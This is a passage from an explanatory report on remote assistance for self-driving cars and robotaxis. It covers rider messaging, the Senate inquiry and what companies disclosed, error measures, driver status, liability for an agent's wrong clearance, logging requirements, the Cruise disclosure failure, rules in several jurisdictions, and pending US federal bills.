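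Riders would start to ignore the messages if they heard too many. If 95% of requests resolved themselves and the car announced every request, only one message in 20 would come when the rider was waiting for a person. Waiting ten seconds before announcing a request would remove most of the unnecessary messages, and a setting could let riders who distrust the car hear more.

False reassurance is harder to prevent. Many passengers would probably take "a person is checking" to mean that someone is watching over the car and will brake if necessary, but Waymo's remote agents don't do either.

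The message also doesn't indicate how likely the agent's answer is to be right. The passenger would see the same words in fog, when the agent is more likely to be wrong. A more careful version would be "We have asked a person about an object ahead. The car is still driving itself." This would at least correct the impression that a person has taken over.

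## Accountability: public records, legal duties and who answers for a wrong decision

No company publishes how often its remote agents are wrong. Senator Markey's investigation in February and March 2026 was the most thorough public attempt to obtain this kind of information, and it showed how little outsiders can learn when companies answer voluntarily.

On 3 February the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) sent the same 14 questions to each of the seven companies. Eleven were about daily operations, including how often cars request help, where agents work, whether they hold driving licences and what the company logs. The other three covered training, internal policies, and every recorded crash or near-miss that remote assistance had contributed to.

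### What the seven companies withheld

None of the seven companies disclosed in its letter how often its agents intervene. May Mobility wrote that its rate changes constantly and that companies have no standard way of measuring it, so published numbers could mislead. Waymo and Tesla claimed trade secrets, and Nuro added that details could create security vulnerabilities. Interiano wrote that the frequency at Aurora "varies" and offered a confidential briefing. Motional and Zoox gave no specific reason.

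The companies disclosed even less when asked about crashes and near-misses. Motional said it had had none in which remote assistance played a part. Zoox pointed to its federal crash reports, Aurora repeated that its agents only advise, and Tesla did not answer. Waymo treated the information as confidential. In its letter, it did not mention the incident in Austin five weeks earlier, when its car passed the school bus, acting on an agent's wrong answer.

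More attention went to the finding that only Waymo had agents overseas, where they need no American licence. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, a Democrat, called the overseas centres an unnecessary risk, partly because foreign laws may govern how they handle data. On 16 February the Office of Representative Buddy Carter (2026), a Republican, asked the Department of Transportation to investigate foreign-based agents.

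Neither office had evidence that agents in the Philippines make more mistakes, and the agent who gave the wrong answer to the car in Austin was in Michigan. Waymo already measures each agent's correctness, so it could compare its centres on the same recorded scenes, which would be a better test than judging agents by their distance from the car.

Markey's staff surveyed the companies and relied on what they chose to write, without inspecting a centre or examining logs. Some of the legal background in the February letter is also old. For example, its statement that only Florida requires remote operators to be in the United States rests on a 2020 paper.

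The letter also said that no federal or state law explicitly required remote operators to be sober. The companies have their own rules. Waymo gives random drug and alcohol tests to 45% of its agents every three months. If each selection is independent, an agent has about a 91% chance of being tested at least once a year.

### Measures that companies could share

May Mobility's objection to publishing a single rate has some merit. The table compares two invented companies over a million miles each. Company A's cars ask for help early and often but resolve 95% of their requests on their own. Company B's cars ask for help only when they are stuck. Agents wrongly clear the car in one of every 500 answers at A and one of every 2,000 at B.

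| Per million miles | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Requests that an agent answers | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong clearances | 10 | 5 |

A's cars send ten times as many requests as B's but depend on an agent half as often. B is still safer by the most important measure, because its agents make half as many dangerous mistakes. Publishing only requests per mile would also reward a company for setting its cars to request help less readily.

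This is a reason to publish several measures together, with common definitions. The share of answers that cars accept would also help, though it is hard to interpret by itself. A 99.9% acceptance rate could mean that the agents are excellent or that the software rarely rejects an answer.

Companies should report the 95th and 99th percentile response times as well as the median. They should also count requests that nobody answered. Otherwise, a night like the San Francisco power cut could make the figures look better, because the longest waits might be left out.

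Wrong clearances are the hardest mistakes to count. If an auditor checked a random sample of 3,000 clearances against pictures the cars took as they drove past, and found none wrong, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than one clearance in 1,000 was wrong.

Such numbers are easy to misread without definitions. Markey's letter cites a former Waymo operator who reportedly said in 2021 that he had to "disengage" the driving system about 30 times a day. Waymo had reported only 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles of California testing in 2020, a discrepancy the letter calls unexplained. The figures may differ because California counts the times a test car leaves automated mode, while a remote agent can advise a car that stays in it.

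Trade secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold a request rate than an error rate or a 99th-percentile waiting time. A request rate reveals a company's progress and labour costs, as Waymo argues, while the other two measures reveal much less about either. Waymo also objects specifically to disclosure in a letter that may become public "without legal assurance of proper protections". That objection would not rule out confidential reports to a regulator, who could then publish totals.

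General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, disclosed its request rate in November 2023, after The New York Times reported on its remote staff. Cruise told CNBC that its cars asked for help about every four to five miles, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said they received assistance 2% to 4% of the time. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, thinks such figures embarrass companies. She told WIRED that frequent interactions would show "how far away truly autonomous vehicles are", according to Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*.

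### Whether the agent is driving

Many legal duties that might fall on remote agents, such as holding a licence, apply to drivers, so companies have a strong interest in whether an agent counts as a driver.

Waymo told the Senate that its car is always in charge of the driving task and that an agent's reply is "just one additional input". Koopman answers that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to the computer that controls a modern car's wheels, yet the person pressing it is driving. In his view, an agent who tells the car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving task.

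He also suggests that a robotaxi may in effect drop from Level 4 to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it requests help. At Level 2 the software steers and controls the speed, but a human must watch the road and remains responsible for the driving.

Miller (2026) defends the opposite view in *Waymo’s Remote Assistance Isn’t Scandalous*. He argues that the agent is not driving because the car checks the agent's advice and can refuse it. He compares the agent to an air traffic controller, and the car's request for help to a taxi driver radioing the dispatcher.

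Markey's letter compares remote assistance agents to aircraft dispatchers, who work on the ground but belong to a regulated profession and decide the flight plan jointly with the captain. Waymo rejects the comparison because dispatchers follow a flight throughout, whereas its agents answer one request and move on.

Miller's argument is weaker when the car cannot check the advice, as in Austin. In his example of scattered cones, the agent says the left lane is open. The car can detect that nothing is in the lane, but not whether the road crew meant to leave it open.

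Koopman's Level 2 comparison does not quite fit either, because Level 2 depends on a person who keeps supervising, and Waymo's agents do not watch the car after they answer. SAE's levels therefore do not describe well a car that acts, unsupervised, on a human answer it cannot check.

Classifying each type of question would be more useful than giving every agent the same label. If the car could detect a wrong answer with its own sensors, the agent is advising it. If not, the agent has made a driving decision, and the company should have to show that the agent was competent and alert. The company would need to show this when an agent identifies a school bus's signals, but not when an agent checks whether a car is clean.

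Bryant Walker Smith told senators on 4 February that "the companies that develop and deploy AVs are the drivers," according to CBS News' *Tesla and Waymo executives defend the safety of self-driving cars*. Treating the company as the driver gives an injured person someone to hold responsible, whatever the remote agent's status, but it does not settle what qualifications the agent needs.

### Who answers for one wrong clearance

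Suppose a car stops for a pale concrete block it cannot classify, and a remote agent employed by an overseas contractor replies that the way is clear. The car hits the block, and a passenger is hurt.

The police would probably take action against the company. A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator for traffic offences. California's Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 law, allows officers to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer from July 2026. The remote agent could get a ticket only if the law treated them as the driver.

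The passenger could in principle sue the agent for negligence, but an employer is usually liable for its employees' mistakes at work and has more money to pay. Here the employer is a contractor in another country. Miller, who otherwise defends remote assistance, accepts that working across borders makes accountability and oversight harder.

Suing the developer is likely to be easier. American law often protects a company from liability for an independent contractor's mistakes, but not for its own. If the developer trained the agent, wrote the question and supervised the work, the passenger could argue that it did one or more of these badly. The passenger could also claim the software was defective because it let one reply outweigh strong lidar evidence of a solid object.

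NHTSA could seek a recall if the software had a safety defect, such as acting on doubtful answers from remote agents. A recall is a poor remedy for a careless or tired agent, who is not part of the vehicle, although a remedy can include changes to remote assistance, as in Waymo's recall over motorway construction zones.

The passenger had no control over the car and would normally be a claimant rather than a defendant. A company might still try to reduce the compensation if the passenger had ignored an instruction to wear a seat belt.

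When a remote agent gives the car a wrong answer about an obstacle, who is responsible depends on the cause. The agent made a personal mistake if the picture was sharp and they pressed the wrong button, but may have done everything right if the picture was frozen. The passenger cannot tell which happened without records, and the company that holds them is also the likely defendant.

### What a log must contain

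To reconstruct a request for help, an investigator needs to know what the car detected, what the agent saw and how the agent's answer changed the car's behaviour. The table lists the records that would show this.

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| The car's sensor data, detected objects, probabilities and software version | How strong the evidence was before the car asked |
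| The exact question, the possible answers and any suggestion on the screen | Whether the wording or the display misled the agent |
| The pictures as the agent saw them, with the time the camera took each one | Whether they were blurred, late or frozen |
| When the car sent the request, and when the agent opened and answered it | Whether the delay came from the queue or the agent |
| When the car received the answer and acted on it | Whether the answer was out of date |
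| The agent's identity, certification, location and time on shift | Whether training or tiredness may have contributed |
| The car's check of the answer, and why it accepted or refused it | Whether the software could have caught the mistake |
| What the object turned out to be | Whether the answer was right |

The car and the centre also need synchronised clocks. If one runs two seconds fast, a stale answer can look current.

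A field for the agent's reason would also help, since it would have removed the ambiguity in the "No" from the Austin case.

All seven companies say they log remote assistance, but none gives a full list of what it records or says how long it keeps the records. At Aurora, recording starts when the specialist opens the remote assistance tool, so it would miss any time the request spent waiting, though the truck may log the request separately.

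May Mobility adds its agents' proposals to the vehicle's log and records their screens throughout each shift. After a session ends, it does not keep the raw data streamed to the agent. The screen recordings may be more useful to an investigator than the raw data, because they show the images at the quality the agent saw.

Companies could store the video without much difficulty. Thirty seconds at 4 Mbit/s takes up 15 megabytes, so even 700,000 requests a week, the most that Waymo's 70 agents could answer under the earlier assumptions, would produce about 10.5 terabytes a week. Privacy is a better reason to limit how long companies keep the video, since it shows pedestrians who never agreed to be filmed. A company could delete routine video after some months but keep video from audited requests, complaints and incidents.

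### What incomplete disclosure cost Cruise

A good log does little for the public if the company does not share its contents. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but struck her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while she was trapped underneath.

Engineers whom Cruise hired to study the crash found that the car moved a second time because its software had mistaken the impact for a side collision. The car moved to the kerb when it should have stayed still.

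Cruise had video of the whole incident. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated at the company's request, staff planned to show regulators the full recording without explaining it. Connection problems interrupted the video in some of the meetings, and staff did not mention the dragging, although Cruise already knew of it. The firm did not find that staff had intended to deceive anyone, but it criticised the company's leadership and its hostile attitude to regulators.

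California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing the safety of the cars and misrepresentation by the company. Cruise later paid $112,500 to the state's utilities commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

These payments were small for a company that had cost General Motors billions of dollars. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, and in December 2024 General Motors ended its funding of the robotaxi business, citing the time and money it would need and growing competition. A complete account on the first day would have avoided the fines for incomplete reporting, but the crash was serious enough that it is impossible to say how much of the other damage would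 have been prevented.

Cruise had to report because there had been a crash. NHTSA's standing order on automated vehicles covers crashes, so a wrong clearance that doesn't lead to one, as in Austin, may never appear in the reports. Waymo and Zoox say they do not ask NHTSA to keep the descriptions in their crash reports confidential, but that makes no difference for incidents they don't have to report.

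### Rules in five jurisdictions

Existing rules place different duties on remote staff. The table summarises the main duties in California, Germany, Britain and China, and under the United Nations vehicle rules.

| Rules | Remote staff | Connection | Records and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: DMV rules and state law | Training, and a suitable licence during driverless testing | A two-way link to the car, which the company must monitor during testing | Sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, and crash reports to the DMV |
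| Germany: Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021 | A "technical supervisor" who can approve manoeuvres and switch off the automated driving | A stable, secure link, and a safe stop if it fails | Approved manoeuvres, outside commands, delay and bandwidth |
| Britain: Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | A licensed operator for journeys without a responsible person on board | Left to detailed regulations | Duties to share safety information, with criminal penalties for false or withheld information |
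| United Nations: draft regulation of January 2026 | Covered by the manufacturer's safety case | Covered by the safety case | Data storage on the vehicle, and reports on safety in service |
| China: Ministry of Transport trial guidelines of 2023 | At least one remote safety officer for every three fully driverless taxis | No general limit on delay | Data from at least 90 seconds before an accident, including remote commands |

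None of these appears to set a maximum delay in milliseconds for remote assistance. Omitting a limit is reasonable if the car can wait safely, but it leaves regulators without a standard for how long a stopped car may block a road while it waits for an agent.

Zoox says its training meets the California DMV's requirements for remote operators. Nuro says the DMV reviews its California-based assistants and adds them to the company's permits. Revised rules, which the DMV proposed in April 2025 and adopted in 2026, distinguish remote assistants from remote drivers. They also require companies to report immobilised cars and to answer calls from the emergency services within 30 seconds. Waymo would have broken that limit repeatedly during the San Francisco power cut.

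The utilities commission, which is responsible for passenger service, required companies in its driverless pilot programme to record conversations between passengers and remote staff and keep the recordings for at least a year. The recordings would include a rider's complaint that the car was about to pass a school bus, but not necessarily the query the car had sent to a remote agent.

German law comes closest to specifying a log. The car must propose manoeuvres to the technical supervisor and supply the data needed to judge them, and it must not carry out an instruction that would endanger people. The vehicle's keeper must store data when the supervisor intervenes and after an accident. The required data include the delay and bandwidth of the connection, which could show whether the supervisor was working from old pictures. The list does not clearly cover the pictures themselves or the wording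 of the question put to the supervisor.

German law also makes the vehicle's keeper liable to injured people without proof of fault, up to set limits, and requires the keeper to carry insurance that covers the technical supervisor. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates the victim first and then seeks to recover the money from whoever was responsible. In both countries, an injured passenger would not have to prove whether the mistake came from the agent, the employer or the software.

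The British government has planned to bring its 2024 Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027, and much depends on regulations still to come. For cases like Cruise's, the Act's most important provisions could be its penalties for withholding information, which become more severe if the information concerns a danger that later kills or seriously injures someone.

The UN draft relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. A company could use its agents' error rates as part of that evidence. The approach is flexible, but the public learns little unless regulators publish what they receive.

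China's one-to-three ratio, since relaxed, addresses workload most directly, but it doesn't account for how many requests each car makes. Under Shenzhen's 2022 regulation, if a fully driverless car is at fault in an accident, its owner or manager pays compensation and can then seek the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the accident.

### Federal bills in the United States

On 31 March 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he was working on a bill to regulate remote assistance. The bill would set standards for agents' location and qualifications and for delay, and would require companies to submit reports. A blog post by Donnelly from around then mentions proposed legislation that would also cap the number of vehicles per agent, but does not name the bill. No such bill has become law. On 20 October, Aued (2026) wrote in *Tuesday’s Headlines Do the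 Robot* that cities and states were still filling the void and that the federal government needed to step in.

Markey already had a narrower bill before the Senate, the AV Safety Data Act, which would make companies report miles travelled, unplanned stops and injuries (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, *Senator Markey Introduces Legislation to Mandate AV Companies Report Traffic Safety Data*, 2026). Counts of unplanned stops would show some of the problems that lead cars to request help, but not whether remote agents answered those requests correctly. A House bill from July would set national standards to keep driverless cars from obstructing emergency services (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026).

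The most detailed proposal on remote staff is in the BUILD America 250 Act and covers commercial vehicles such as trucks and buses. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reports that a House committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May. Despite the paper's title, the full House had not yet voted. The bill would require remote drivers to hold the right licence and work in the United States, and it would count time spent monitoring a vehicle as driving time. An expert committee would recommend how many vehicles one person may be responsible for.

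The bill's wording is relevant to the dispute over who drives. Peters and colleagues quote the phrase "remote assistants performing covered aspects of the dynamic driving task", which implies that an assistant can do some of the driving. This would matter in practice at Aurora, whose agents work 12-hour shifts, because federal rules generally limit truck drivers to 11 hours of driving before they must rest. Those shifts might be too long if the agents were monitoring trucks in the bill's sense, but the limit might not apply if they were only answering requests.

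The main federal proposal for robotaxis is the SELF DRIVE Act. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that the bill would override state laws on automated vehicles. A House panel approved it 12 to 11 in February, and Smart Cities Dive reports that Debbie Dingell, the Democrat who had co-sponsored it, withdrew her support and voted no. By mid-June, the parties on the responsible committee had still not reached agreement.

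An early draft would also have replaced NHTSA's crash-reporting order with a national database. FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* explains that companies would report certain crashes and, every quarter, the miles they drove in commercial service. State and local agencies could use the database but could not require companies to report crashes it already covered. This database, too, would leave out a remote assistant's wrong answers if they led to no crash, and states might lose the power to require reports of them.
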